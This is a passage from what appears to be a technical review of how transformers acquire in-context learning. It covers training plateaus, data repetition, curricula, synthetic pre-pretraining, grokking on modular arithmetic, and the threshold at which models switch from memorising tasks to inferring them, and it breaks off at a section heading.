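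The two studies also measure the plateau differently. Kim and colleagues used online training, so their plateau is in the training loss. Fu and colleagues trained for many epochs on 100,000 fixed sequences and defined the plateau by accuracy on new images, so some of the delay they found could come from overfitting to the training images.

### Repetition

The data can also help the model find the right tokens. *The emergence of sparse attention*, by Zucchet and colleagues, studies this in a task with $T$ tokens, each made of $d$ random numbers. The correct answer is a fixed linear function of one token, and the model has to learn both which token matters and what function to apply to it. Since the function never changes, this isn't in-context learning, but the task makes the growth of attention easy to calculate.

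Let $w$ measure how much of the function the model has learned, and $\Delta a$ how strongly it favours the right token. Both start at zero. Near the start of training, in a simplified model with one attention layer, they grow at the rates

$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx \frac{1 + \Delta a}{T\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt} \approx \frac{w}{T\sqrt{d}}$$

At first only $w$ can grow, because the right token contributes $1/T$ of what the model reads even when attention is uniform. Attention starts to move once $w$ has grown a little, and then each speeds up the other. For small $t$, the solution is

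$$w \approx \frac{t}{T\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \Delta a \approx \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t}{T\sqrt{d}}\right)^2$$

So attention grows with the square of training time, as it did in the experiment of Gibson and colleagues when they removed its direct slope. The time until the loss has fallen by a fraction $\varepsilon$ is about

$$t_\varepsilon \approx \frac{T\sqrt{d}}{2}\ln\left(\varepsilon\, T\sqrt{d}\right)$$

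The logarithm changes slowly, so the wait is roughly proportional to $T\sqrt{d}$.

If the relevant token appears $B$ times in the sequence, uniform attention gives it $B$ times as much weight. This is equivalent to replacing $T$ with $T/B$, so the plateau should be about a quarter as long when the token appears four times. Simulations of the simplified model closely matched this prediction.

The researchers then trained standard two-layer transformers, first on a more realistic version of this task and then on a recall task. The prompt in the recall task lists pairs of tokens and repeats the first token of one pair, and the model has to give the second. This does require in-context learning, and an induction head can solve it. The table shows how much longer the plateau gets, according to power laws fitted to the results:

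| Change | Simplified model | Transformer, same kind of task | Transformer, recall task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many tokens (or pairs) | 2.0 times | 1.7 times | 4.8 times |
| Twice the dimension (or vocabulary) | 1.4 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |

The theory correctly predicts the direction of each effect, but not its size. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the number of pairs has such a large effect because the model has to learn two attention patterns together, and a longer list slows both. This would also explain why the fitted exponent for pairs, 2.25, is close to the exponent of 2 in the quadratic law from *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*.

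Repetition within a prompt shortened the plateau in the recall task by up to a factor of four. In 2022, Chan and colleagues called this kind of repetition burstiness and found that it favours in-context learning over in-weights learning. For example, a name that is rare in general may appear many times in one news story. The experiments of Zucchet and colleagues suggest that burstiness has this effect partly because it helps the induction head form sooner.

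Repetition across prompts also helps. In the first task, the researchers replaced the relevant token with one particular token in a fraction $p$ of the sequences. The model learns that token's part of the function early, which gives attention something to work with, and this then speeds up learning of the rest. The predicted plateau is shorter by a factor of

$$\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}$$

With $d = 64$, this factor is about 4 for $p = 0.5$ but only 1.2 for $p = 0.1$. The plateau was also shorter in tests on data without repetition. In the recall task, making two tokens appear as the query more often than the others gave a speed-up of up to a factor of two.

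Repetition can also teach the model the wrong rule. If the query appears several times in a prompt with the same value, the model can often answer correctly by choosing the most frequent value, without matching the query to anything, but this fails when nothing repeats. With too much repetition, the training loss fell faster than usual, but accuracy on prompts without repetition was worse. In some runs, this accuracy started to rise very late in training, which the researchers compare to grokking and attribute to the few prompts without repetition that remained in the training data.

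These results can be reconciled with those on mixing. When a few tokens recur often, the model gets a strong signal about one part of the problem, and learning that part makes the rest easier. In the theory of Kwon and colleagues, mixing has a similar effect because it concentrates the variance on the shared directions. So variety may help when the tasks have a common part, and repetition may help when the repeated part helps the model start forming the right circuit. Neither argument determines how many distinct tasks a model needs to generalise to new ones.

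### Curricula and optimisers

Researchers can also change the order of the data. In 2022, Garg and colleagues used a curriculum that began with simpler functions and shorter prompts. *When Context Sticks* (2026) summarises a later study by Bhasin and colleagues, which compared three ways to train on several function families: training on each family in turn, choosing families at random, and gradually adding harder families while continuing to sample the earlier ones. Models trained the third way tended to do best, and they converged on some tasks where the others failed.

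*Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) reports a case where the order of the training tasks mattered more than their variety. The transformers had to continue number sequences, each generated by one of several rules that compute the next number from earlier ones. In some settings, models failed to generalise when they trained on all the rules from the start, but succeeded when the researchers added one rule at a time. A two-layer model could learn five rules this way, and a four-layer model could learn ten. Accuracy on the first rule dropped when the researchers added the second, then recovered with further training.

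These rules all belong to one family, so the result is more about task diversity than task mixing. It also concerns whether a model generalises at all, not only how long it takes. Still, it counts against a simple recommendation to train on everything at once.

With the same data, the length of the plateau can also depend on the optimiser. When Zucchet and colleagues replaced Adam, a close relative of AdamW, with plain stochastic gradient descent, the plateau became much longer and its length depended more strongly on task difficulty.

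Spectral gradient descent, which removes the successive plateaus in linear attention, is a simplified version of Muon, a newer optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* warns that when all the heads learn at once, they may learn related concepts independently instead of forming a common representation. If task mixing helps because the tasks share structure, Muon could weaken that benefit, though the mixing experiments used only Adam.

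*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) found that Muon's advantage over Adam in language models comes mainly from the feedforward layers and the weights that determine what an attention head passes on. Muon was also better at learning rare associations. The weights that determine where a head attends contributed less, so this isn't direct evidence that models learn attention patterns sooner with Muon. Muon might still speed this up indirectly, because attention can't start learning until the output weights have made some progress.

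### Training on synthetic data first

If part of the plateau is the time needed to form a general-purpose circuit, a model could form that circuit on easily generated artificial data before it sees any ordinary text. Researchers call this pre-pretraining. They often use Dyck sequences, which are strings of correctly matched brackets.

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, tested the idea on small transformers with a recall task of 30 key–value pairs. Accuracy was 98% after training on Dyck sequences, compared with 10% without them. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the tokens within the sequences, and mostly disappeared when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. Simply encouraging the model to concentrate its attention on fewer tokens didn't reproduce the benefit.

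For models with up to 1.3 billion weights trained on ordinary data, adding 0.1–0.3% of artificial data at the start improved the results. These models reached the same loss as models trained without artificial data while using 55% of the original data for web text and 67% for code.

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, provide the clearest evidence about what such a model carries over. They trained models with 127 million weights in two stages, the second always on English text. Between stages they replaced the tokenizer, embeddings and output layer, so nothing tied to particular tokens could carry over. A first stage on English still lowered perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 45% after 10 million words of the second stage. First stages on German and Turkish lowered it by 35% and 37%, so most of the benefit wasn't specific to English.

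The advantage grew as the pretrained model's induction heads began to work and shrank when the untrained model formed its own, between about 15 and 30 million words. To test whether the circuit was responsible, the researchers copied parts of the pretrained model into an otherwise random one. They also did the reverse, resetting the same parts of the pretrained model to random values. The table shows how much of the benefit was left after 30 million words:

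| Parts | Copied into a random model | Reset in the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
| First layer only | 14% | 30% |
| The six circuit heads without the first layer | 15% | 59% |

The first layer matters because it writes the same vector at every position, which the previous-token heads use to attend by position alone. The researchers also built the circuit by hand, using measurements from the pretrained model but none of its weights. The hand-built circuit gave 102% of the benefit, so the head start doesn't require knowledge of language. This is a stronger version of Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments, with a model that learns ordinary text.

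Forming induction heads earlier doesn't guarantee a better model in the long run. After 300 million words, the English first stage gave an advantage of only 0.8%, within the noise. A first stage on Shuffle-Dyck, a bracket language in which different types of bracket may cross, still gave a 3% advantage, although it hadn't made induction heads form any sooner. The 3% figure comes from a single model, and the researchers didn't investigate what that model had learned.

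Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, are more sceptical about the practical benefits. They first reproduced an earlier result in which pre-pretraining on artificial data from cellular automata improved perplexity by 5.4%. They then made the initial token embeddings smaller, which improved the model without pre-pretraining by 9.0% and left no detectable difference between models with and without it. With well-chosen starting weights, artificial data still helped models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not those trained on a billion.

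In those comparisons, the models trained on artificial data got extra computation. When Stern and colleagues held total computation fixed, no kind of artificial data improved the loss on ordinary text, even when the alternative was to repeat the same 100 million tokens. This is hard to reconcile with the savings Jiang and colleagues report, but the two studies used different artificial tasks. Jiang and colleagues showed that their benefit came from the arrangement of the weights and not just their size, but this doesn't settle whether better starting weights would have helped the ordinary model just as much.

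The results can also vary between identical runs. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) repeated each set-up three times and found that some combinations of artificial and natural language improved results in one run and worsened them in another. The gains were more consistent for small models trained on English.

Stern and colleagues also found that models begin to forget the artificial data as soon as training switches to ordinary text. Keeping 5% artificial data in every batch prevented this, but didn't produce a consistently significant improvement on ordinary text.

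## When does in-context learning grok in the strict sense?

Grokking requires a fixed set of training tasks or examples, which most of the experiments so far didn't have. In-context learning groks in the strict sense if a model first fits its training tasks and only much later solves held-out tasks, or held-out inputs to tasks it has already learned. Experiments on modular arithmetic come closest, but probably none of them clearly meets both conditions.

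### Finding a hidden rule from examples

He and colleagues turned the table-filling problem of Power and colleagues into an in-context task. Each task is a rule

$$z = ax + by \bmod 29$$

with its own pair of hidden numbers $(a, b)$, so there are $29^2 = 841$ possible tasks. A prompt contains 32 triples $(x, y, z)$ that all follow the same rule, and the model has to predict each $z$ from the triples before it. It never sees $a$ or $b$.

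The same problem with 7 in place of 29 is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the prompt starts with the triples (1, 2, 6) and (2, 1, 4). Writing ≡ for "leaves the same remainder when divided by 7", they give two equations:

$$a + 2b \equiv 6, \qquad 2a + b \equiv 4$$

Doubling the first equation gives $2a + 4b \equiv 12 \equiv 5$. Subtracting the second equation gives $3b \equiv 1$, so $b = 5$, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1. Then $a \equiv 6 - 10 \equiv 3$. For the query (4, 3), 3 × 4 + 5 × 3 = 27, so the answer is the remainder, 6.

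Two triples determine the rule unless one input is a multiple of the other. For example, the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 4) give the same equation twice. With 29 as the modulus, two random triples determine the rule about 96% of the time, so a prompt with 32 triples contains far more information than necessary.

A model trained on only a few rules can do without the algebra. If it has stored those rules, it can check which one fits the examples and apply it, much like the stored-list solution in the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues. It could also store the answers themselves, rule by rule, and then it would fail on any input missing from the training data. He and colleagues held out both tasks and inputs to tell these solutions apart. This gives four test sets, and they found models with four different patterns of success:

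| Pattern | Seen tasks, seen inputs | Seen tasks, new inputs | New tasks, seen inputs | New tasks, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution memorisation | Yes | No | No | No |
| In-distribution generalisation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Out-of-distribution memorisation | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Out-of-distribution generalisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means an accuracy of at least 75% on the last triple of the prompt. In out-of-distribution memorisation, a model can infer a new rule but apply it only to pairs $(x, y)$ from training.

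### How many tasks it takes

The number of training tasks mattered most for solving new ones. Six-layer models solved new tasks when they trained on at least 256 of the 841 possible tasks, about 30%. Success on new inputs also depended on how many of the 841 possible inputs the training data included. The models needed more training tasks with the larger moduli 37 and 47, which allow more possible tasks.

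He et al. explain the shift by limited storage. Once there are too many tasks for the model to store, it has to work out the rule from the prompt. The results for shallower models are consistent with this. A two-layer model never showed the second pattern and went straight from memorising to solving new tasks as the number of tasks increased, presumably because it had no room for a long list of rules. Models needed at least two layers to solve new tasks at all.

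But these patterns come from separate training runs, not from successive stages of one run. For each combination of task number and input fraction, the researchers picked the best of three runs and stopped it early, before any later decline. The shift near 256 tasks therefore resembles emergence with model size, except that the number of tasks varies instead. We can't tell from it whether a single model fitted its training tasks first and solved new ones later.

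### Do the models fit their training tasks first?

He and colleagues do describe such an order, in which the model first learns to solve the training tasks and later, if there are enough of them, combines what it has learned into a general solution. They plot accuracy on training tasks and on new tasks during training, but they don't quantify the delay.

Two of their other results don't fit the textbook picture well. One is that models with high accuracy on new tasks had lower accuracy on their training tasks, with the largest drop in the two-layer models. In ordinary grokking, training accuracy reaches nearly 100% and stays there while test accuracy catches up. He and colleagues interpret the drop as a change of method, from looking up stored tasks to working out the rule. This is plausible, but it means the models that generalise may never have fitted all their training tasks.

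The other result comes from tracking a four-layer model's accuracy on each of its 256 training tasks. The model learned six tasks almost immediately and the rest much later, so during the plateau it had yet to learn about 98% of its training tasks. A plateau of this kind is in the training loss, so it is abrupt learning and not grokking.

Plateaus in the training loss were a serious problem in these experiments. When the researchers chose tasks at random and built batches in the usual way, the loss typically stalled at around 3.0, not far below the 3.4 that a model gets by assigning equal probability to all 29 answers. They avoided this by choosing tasks in groups of four that combine two values of $a$ with two values of $b$, such as (3, 5), (3, 8), (6, 5) and (6, 8), so that a model that has learned a value in one task can use it in another. They also included every training task equally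 often in each batch and gave all the tasks the same inputs.

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They created tasks from a standard set of handwritten digit images by scrambling the pixels with a random linear transformation and shuffling the labels. The model saw labelled images from one task and had to label more images from it. With 1,024 or 16,384 training tasks, the model memorised the tasks. With 65,536, it learned a general method that also worked on new tasks.

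The researchers then tried to make the memorising models grok, using weight decay of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0. Strong weight decay had helped in Power and colleagues' experiments. None of these models generalised later. This result is particularly informative for 16,384 tasks, because doubling the number of tasks a few more times would have been enough for the model to generalise. Still, it applies only to the length of training they tried, and ordinary grokking can take a thousand times as long as fitting the training data.

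In another experiment, Kirsch and colleagues trained a smaller model from 32 starting points for each number of tasks. At around 6,000 tasks, some runs ended up memorising and others generalising, with almost none in between. With well over 6,000 tasks, every run generalised. Chance therefore seems to determine which solution a model reaches near this boundary. If memorising models usually went on to grok, we would expect at least some runs to be partway between the two.

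### Uncertainty before and after generalisation

In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, Qchohi and Rossi (2026) returned to the arithmetic task of He and colleagues to find out whether a model's uncertainty about its own answers reveals when it starts to generalise.

Their measure is epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from not knowing which weights are right. To estimate it, they sampled several plausible versions of the weights and compared the predictions:

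$$\text{EU} = H\left[\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_s\right] - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H[p_s]$$

Here $p_s$ is the set of probabilities from version $s$, and the entropy $H$ is high when a prediction is spread over many answers. Suppose one version gives the answer 6 a probability of 0.99 and the answer 2 a probability of 0.01, and a second version does the opposite. Their average gives 0.5 to each answer and has an entropy of 0.693, but each version's own entropy is only 0.056, so the epistemic uncertainty is the difference, 0.637. If both versions had given each answer 0.5, the difference would be zero and all the uncertainty would be aleatoric, which is the kind that remains even when the versions agree.

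Qchohi and Rossi used two ways of sampling the weights:

- IVON is a training method that maintains a mean and a variance for every weight, so it can produce samples at any point in training.
- The last-layer Laplace approximation starts from a model that has finished ordinary training. It estimates how far the weights of the output layer could move without fitting the data much worse, and leaves all other weights fixed.

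The models had six layers and trained on 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 tasks, using 30% to 80% of the inputs. Each combination was run with four random seeds, for a total of 120 runs per method. Training lasted 100,000 steps, or 200,000 with 512 tasks.

With 256 or 512 training tasks, both kinds of model solved new tasks on inputs from training. New tasks on new inputs were harder. The ordinarily trained models solved them in a wider range of settings, while the IVON models did well only when they had trained on most of the inputs. Epistemic uncertainty was high in models with few training tasks and dropped sharply at 256 and 512, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed high. These results confirm the shift that He and colleagues found, but they again come from comparing finished models.

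During training, epistemic uncertainty peaked before accuracy crossed the researchers' threshold, and then collapsed. This timing is the more relevant result for the question of grokking. The researchers sometimes describe the collapse as coinciding with the jump in accuracy and sometimes as coming before it. They fitted the Laplace approximation only to final models, so the evidence on timing appears to come from IVON alone.

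This signal could be useful because it needs no labels. Anyone with unanswered prompts could sample the weights, measure how much the predictions disagree, and get a hint that the model is about to generalise. A single low reading wouldn't be enough, because an untrained model that gives every answer the same probability also has almost no epistemic uncertainty. One has to see the uncertainty rise and then fall. The signal also depends on the quality of the prompt, since replacing some of the answers in the examples with random numbers raised epistemic uncertainty, more so with the Laplace method.

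Qchohi and Rossi call the transition grokking, but they evaluate the model only on the three held-out test sets, not the training set. Their results show that generalisation comes late and that uncertainty changes around the same time, but not that the model had already fitted its training tasks.

### A delay in linear regression

To explain the timing, Qchohi and Rossi replaced the transformer with ordinary linear regression on $d$ inputs and $n$ training examples. Training gradually improves an estimate of the weights and of the uncertainty about them. This model has no prompts and only one task. The important quantity is the ratio $\lambda = d/n$, which is below 1.

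The delay arises because a finite sample doesn't cover all directions equally well. Across all possible inputs, every direction varies by the same amount. In the training sample, some directions happen to vary less. If $\nu$ is the variance of the sample in some direction, the error in the weights along that direction shrinks at the rate

$$\frac{n}{\sigma^2}\nu + \frac{1}{\tau^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\tau^2$ is the variance that the prior (the model's assumption before seeing any data) gives to the weights. Directions with a small $\nu$ are slow to learn. An error there has little effect on the training loss, because the training inputs hardly vary in that direction, but it counts fully towards the test loss. The training loss can therefore look nearly finished while the test loss is still high.

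When $n$ and $d$ are large, the smallest variance is $(1 - \sqrt{\lambda})^2$. Late in training this direction dominates, and the remaining test loss is larger than the remaining training loss by a factor of $1/(1 - \sqrt{\lambda})^2$. Both shrink at the same rate from then on, so the test loss reaches any given level later than the training loss, by

$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\ln\dfrac{1}{1 - \sqrt{\lambda}}}{\dfrac{n}{\sigma^2}(1 - \sqrt{\lambda})^2 + \dfrac{1}{\tau^2}}$$

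We can see how strongly this depends on $\lambda$ by ignoring the prior term $1/\tau^2$ and measuring time in units of $\sigma^2/n$:

| | $\lambda = 0.25$ | $\lambda = 0.81$ |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest variance, $(1 - \sqrt{\lambda})^2$ | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Remaining test loss compared with training loss | 4 times | 100 times |
| Delay | $0.69/0.25 \approx 2.8$ | $2.30/0.01 \approx 230$ |

With $n/\sigma^2$ held fixed, the delay is about 83 times as long in the second case. Most of the increase comes from the slowest direction, which takes 25 times as long to learn. The larger gap between the two losses multiplies the delay by a further 3.3. The prior acts like weight decay and shortens the longest delays most. If $1/\tau^2$ is 1% of $n/\sigma^2$, the delay for $\lambda = 0.81$ halves to about 115, while the delay for $\lambda = 0.25$ barely changes.

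Regression has no right or wrong answers, so Qchohi and Rossi count a prediction as correct when its squared error is below a tolerance $\varepsilon$. They measure how uncertain it is whether a prediction from randomly sampled weights will be correct. This uncertainty peaks when the chance of a correct prediction is 50%, which happens when the remaining loss is about $1.1\varepsilon$. An accuracy of 95% requires a remaining loss of $\varepsilon/8$, almost nine times lower. The peak therefore comes before the model is accurate, as it did in the transformer. The peak comes later on test data than on training data, and the gap follows the same formula as the delay in the loss.

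The tolerance measure requires the correct answer, so it isn't label-free, and the researchers used a different measure for the transformer. When they apply standard epistemic uncertainty to the same linear model, it rises or falls steadily if the uncertainty in every direction starts on the same side of its final value. The peak in the linear model therefore depends at least partly on how they define uncertainty, which makes its agreement with the transformer weaker evidence than it may seem.

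The linear model shows that test performance can improve long after training performance without any sudden discovery of a better method, but it can't show why a transformer's delay depends on the number of tasks. It has no prompt, no attention heads that might start to retrieve the right examples, and no stored tasks that a general method could replace, and its features never change. The ratio $d/n$ also has no clear counterpart in a transformer, so we can't use the formula to predict a delay in training steps.

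### Gradual circuit formation

Explanations of ordinary grokking mostly concern networks that learn a single table or function. In one of the best known, Nanda and colleagues divide the training of their addition network into memorisation, circuit formation and clean-up, during which weight decay removes the stored answers. *ExPLAIND* (2025) also begins with memorisation, but proposes that the network next builds a chain of useful representations and then aligns its embeddings with its output layer.

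He and colleagues found some evidence of a comparable circuit in the in-context task. One attention head arranges numbers around a circle according to their logarithms modulo 29, which turns multiplication into addition. A number's logarithm here is the exponent $k$ for which $27^k$ leaves that number as its remainder when divided by 29. Since $27^1 = 27$ and $27^2$ leaves a remainder of 4, the logarithms of 27 and 4 are 1 and 2. The product of 27 and 4 is 108, which leaves a remainder of 21, and the logarithm of 21 is 1 + 2 = 3. The head combines two such circles, one for each number in a pair. This structure was clear in models that solved new tasks and deteriorated in models trained on fewer tasks.

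But He and colleagues examined models only after training, so it is unknown whether the circles form gradually during the plateau or all at once when accuracy jumps. Researchers could test this by removing the circular structure at many points during training and measuring how much performance drops, as Nanda and colleagues did with their five frequencies.

Clean-up might also explain why models that generalise have lower accuracy on training tasks. If an imperfect general method replaces stored answers, the model will get some training cases wrong that it could otherwise have looked up. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the general circuit was good enough to replace the stored answers without lowering training accuracy. He and colleagues' two-layer models had a less reliable method, which mostly worked when the query was a multiple of an earlier input.

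Another question for the in-context case is whether one circuit can serve many tasks. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on several arithmetic operations modulo 97 at once, with an input symbol indicating the operation. On some mixtures, the model generalised on all the operations at the same time, and sooner than it would have on one alone. In other mixtures, the operations interfered with one another and the model never reached a good solution. He and colleagues' tasks all consist of the same multiplications and additions, which should make a circuit easier to share, but their models still needed carefully arranged batches to learn them.

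### Cheaper solutions under weight decay

In 2023, Varma and colleagues proposed that a general solution eventually replaces a memorising one because it is more efficient. In Furuta and colleagues' summary, a generalising circuit can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights than a memorising circuit. Weight decay penalises large weights, so training gradually shifts from the memorising circuit to the generalising one, even when both fit the training data.

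This account carries over to in-context learning, because storing more tasks takes more weight, while a general method need not take more as tasks are added. Suppose storing each task takes one unit of weight and the general method takes 200. Storing 100 tasks then takes less weight than the general method, but storing 300 takes more. The account therefore predicts a threshold in the number of tasks, which fits the shift near 256. For ordinary grokking, *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes a similar threshold in the amount of data. Below it, networks generalise only partly, and a network that has already grokked can lose the ability to generalise if it trains further on too little data.

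However, limited storage also predicts a threshold, even without weight decay. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary weight decay while keeping the number of tasks fixed, and see whether the threshold or the delay moves. He and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 5 when tuning their two-layer models, but don't report the effect on the delay. The experiment by Kirsch and colleagues comes closest to such a test, and its result counts somewhat against the efficiency account, because even strong weight decay didn't move their models from the memorising solution to the general one. Perhaps the general method still wasn't more efficient at 16,384 tasks, or the shift would have taken longer than they trained.

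The role of weight decay is disputed even for ordinary grokking. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, compared two set-ups for addition modulo 113, with a limit of 50,000 epochs. The first used ordinary one-layer transformers with weight decay. The second had no weight decay, but it forced the model's internal vectors to have length 1, normalised the output weights, made the outputs larger and gave the model wave-like features to start with. Only 8 of 25 models generalised in the first set-up, after about 37,000 epochs on average, while all 25 generalised in the second, after about 770 epochs.

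Hampton and colleagues then varied four components separately. The wave-like starting features were not necessary. When they fixed the length of the internal vectors but left out both weight decay and normalised output weights, no run generalised. This suggests that other limits on size can replace weight decay, but fixing the length of the vectors also changes the scale of the model's outputs, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

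Weight decay might also matter more for whether a network generalises than for whether generalisation is delayed. In the theoretical model of *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, the delay can persist without weight decay, but regularisation determines whether the model can reach a given level of test accuracy. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) summarises a related finding by Manir and Rupa that, on modular addition, a network with too little weight decay fits its training data but stays at low test accuracy, while one with too much can't form the representation that generalisation requires.

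### From fixed features to learned features

A third line of research attributes grokking to a change in how the network learns. Early in training, in what researchers call the lazy regime, a network can behave almost like a linear model whose features come from its random starting weights. Such a model can often fit the training data without generalising. Later, in the rich regime, the network changes its features to suit the task.

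It isn't obvious why the features should keep changing once the network gives the right answer to every training example. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, propose that weight decay is responsible because it prevents the network from fitting the training data exactly. They derive how much error remains in each component of the correct output after the initial fit. For a network with one hidden layer, the remaining fraction is

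$$\frac{2\lambda_W}{\Lambda + 2\lambda_W}$$

where $\lambda_W$ is the weight decay (suitably scaled) and $\Lambda$ measures how strongly the current features can change that component. If $\lambda_W = 0.01$, a component with $\Lambda = 1$ keeps an error of 2%, but one with $\Lambda = 0.02$ keeps 50%. The largest relative errors are therefore in the parts of the task that the features represent poorly. These errors keep pushing the features to improve, while weight decay shrinks them. The label with the highest output can be correct throughout, so accuracy doesn't reveal any of this.

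According to this theory, the time to generalise is proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda_W)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_W$ is the weight decay, so halving the weight decay should double the time. Pracher and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 23 with 7,560 small networks, each with a different combination of learning rate and weight decay. The results matched the prediction across the range where networks grokked. A grid of 1,890 one-layer transformers showed the same scaling, although transformers violate one of the theory's assumptions. With too much weight decay, networks failed to generalise or even to fit the training data.

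The timing alone doesn't prove that changing features cause the delay. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking can occur in ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay), where the features are fixed. Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that such models show the same dependence on $\eta\lambda_W$. Their better evidence comes from a network learning addition modulo 97. They measured how the network would respond to small changes in its weights, and found that wave-like patterns suited to addition kept getting sharper after training accuracy had levelled off. Linking these features to generalisation still relies on simplifying assumptions, including that correcting an error in one component strengthens the features for that component.

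For in-context learning, the evidence conflicts on whether delayed generalisation involves learning new features. The linear model of Qchohi and Rossi has a delay with fixed features, while the circular structure that He and colleagues found suggests that transformers learn new features when they generalise to new tasks. The explanations can also overlap, since a circuit that forms gradually is a case of features changing, and weight decay might drive the change. According to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, a survey by Bertolotti and Cazzola found that support for explanations of grokking is uneven across tasks, architectures and training settings. So an explanation that works for a single addition table may not work for a model that has to infer the rule from its prompt.

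All three accounts also assume that the network memorises first, but none by itself explains why. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) treats grokking in modular arithmetic as a competition between memorising and generalising, whose speeds both depend on model size. If memorising is faster, the model fits its training data early and generalisation can come later. The same comparison could apply to in-context learning, where the number of tasks might also affect which solution the model reaches first.

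## Why do models memorise tasks first, and why can in-context learning fade again?

A model trained on a finite number of tasks can make good predictions in two ways. It can recognise which training task a prompt comes from, or it can infer the task from the examples in the prompt, as if the task were new. Models usually learn to recognise tasks when there are few of them, and to infer them when there are many. When the number is in between, some models first learn to infer tasks and later lose that ability.

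### Recognising a task or working it out

Suppose a model has trained on only two tasks, multiplying by 2 and multiplying by 3.5, with noise of variance 0.25 in the answers. Its prompt then contains the pairs (1, 3.2) and (2, 5.8) from a new task, multiplying by 3. The stored-list formula that Raventós and colleagues used gives almost all the weight to 3.5, which fits the pairs far better than 2. The model therefore estimates the multiplier as 3.50, and more examples won't improve the estimate.

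The general method for this problem is ridge regression, which fits a line to the examples and pulls the estimate slightly towards zero. For a single multiplier, it gives

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_j x_j y_j}{\sum_j x_j^2 + \sigma^2} = \frac{14.8}{5 + 0.25} = 2.82$$

and the estimate gets closer to 3 as the prompt gets longer. If the multiplier had been 3.5 and the noise the same, ridge regression would have given 3.30 and the stored list 3.50. Recognising a task therefore takes fewer examples, but it works only for tasks from training.

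Gibson and colleagues found a circuit for recognition in transformers trained on a fixed set of Markov chains. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring tokens into a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence. This average identifies the chain, and the last feedforward layer uses it to look up that chain's probabilities. When the researchers inserted the average from one chain's sequence into a sequence from another chain, the network predicted with the first chain's probabilities. Unlike an induction head, this circuit doesn't look for earlier matches with the current token.

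### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues studied the switch between the two methods in linear regression with 8 inputs and up to 16 examples per prompt. With more than about 64 training tasks, their eight-layer transformer moved gradually from the stored-list formula towards ridge regression, and got better at new tasks.

To find out whether there was a sharp boundary, the researchers doubled and quadrupled the amount of training data without adding tasks. With up to $2^{14}$ (about 16,000) tasks, the extra data helped the model memorise, as one would expect. But with $2^{15}$ (about 33,000) or more, extra training brought the model closer to ridge regression, although the stored list would still have given a lower training loss. The task-diversity threshold is the number of tasks at which the effect of further training reverses.

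The model's training tasks didn't cover enough of the possibilities to explain why it generalised. At the threshold, the stored-list formula still did much worse than ridge regression on new tasks. The model also did better on new tasks than a blurred version of the stored list, in which each task covered a range of similar ones, so an imprecise memory of the training tasks isn't a sufficient explanation either. The threshold only roughly doubled each time the researchers doubled the number of inputs, from 8 to 16 and then to 32, though the space of possible tasks grows exponentially.

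The threshold also depends on the model. A smaller, four-layer transformer had a threshold between about 2,000 and 4,000 tasks, and making this model deeper or wider raised the threshold. Widening the larger model did not change its threshold. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made the predictions less accurate.

### A storage limit or a race

One explanation of the threshold is that the model runs out of room to store tasks, as He and colleagues suggested for modular arithmetic. This would explain why the small model's threshold rose with its size.

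The other explanation is that a memorising circuit and a general circuit compete during training. More tasks take longer to memorise, but the time to form a general circuit depends little on their number. Whichever circuit becomes useful first removes most of the error, which leaves little gradient to train the other. A network may therefore generalise even if it has the capacity to memorise every task.

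Gibson and colleagues give a short version of the argument. Suppose a network mixes the predictions of two circuits, which give the correct next token the probabilities $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$:

$$\pi = \theta\,\pi_a + (1-\theta)\,\pi_b, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \pi$$

Gradient descent changes the mixing weight $\theta$ in proportion to $(\pi_a - \pi_b)/\pi$, so the better circuit gains weight. The gradient reaching circuit $a$ has the factor $\theta/\pi$, and the one reaching circuit $b$ has the factor $(1-\theta)/\pi$.

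If $\pi_a = 0.3$, $\pi_b = 0.4$ and $\theta = 0.5$, then $\theta$ falls. When it reaches 0.1, the factor for circuit $a$ has dropped from 1.43 to 0.26, even if neither circuit has changed. Circuit $a$ now improves more slowly, so the gap between the circuits widens. If the mixing weight changes faster than the circuits do, a small early lead can decide the outcome, regardless of which circuit would have been better in the end.

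### Testing the race against capacity

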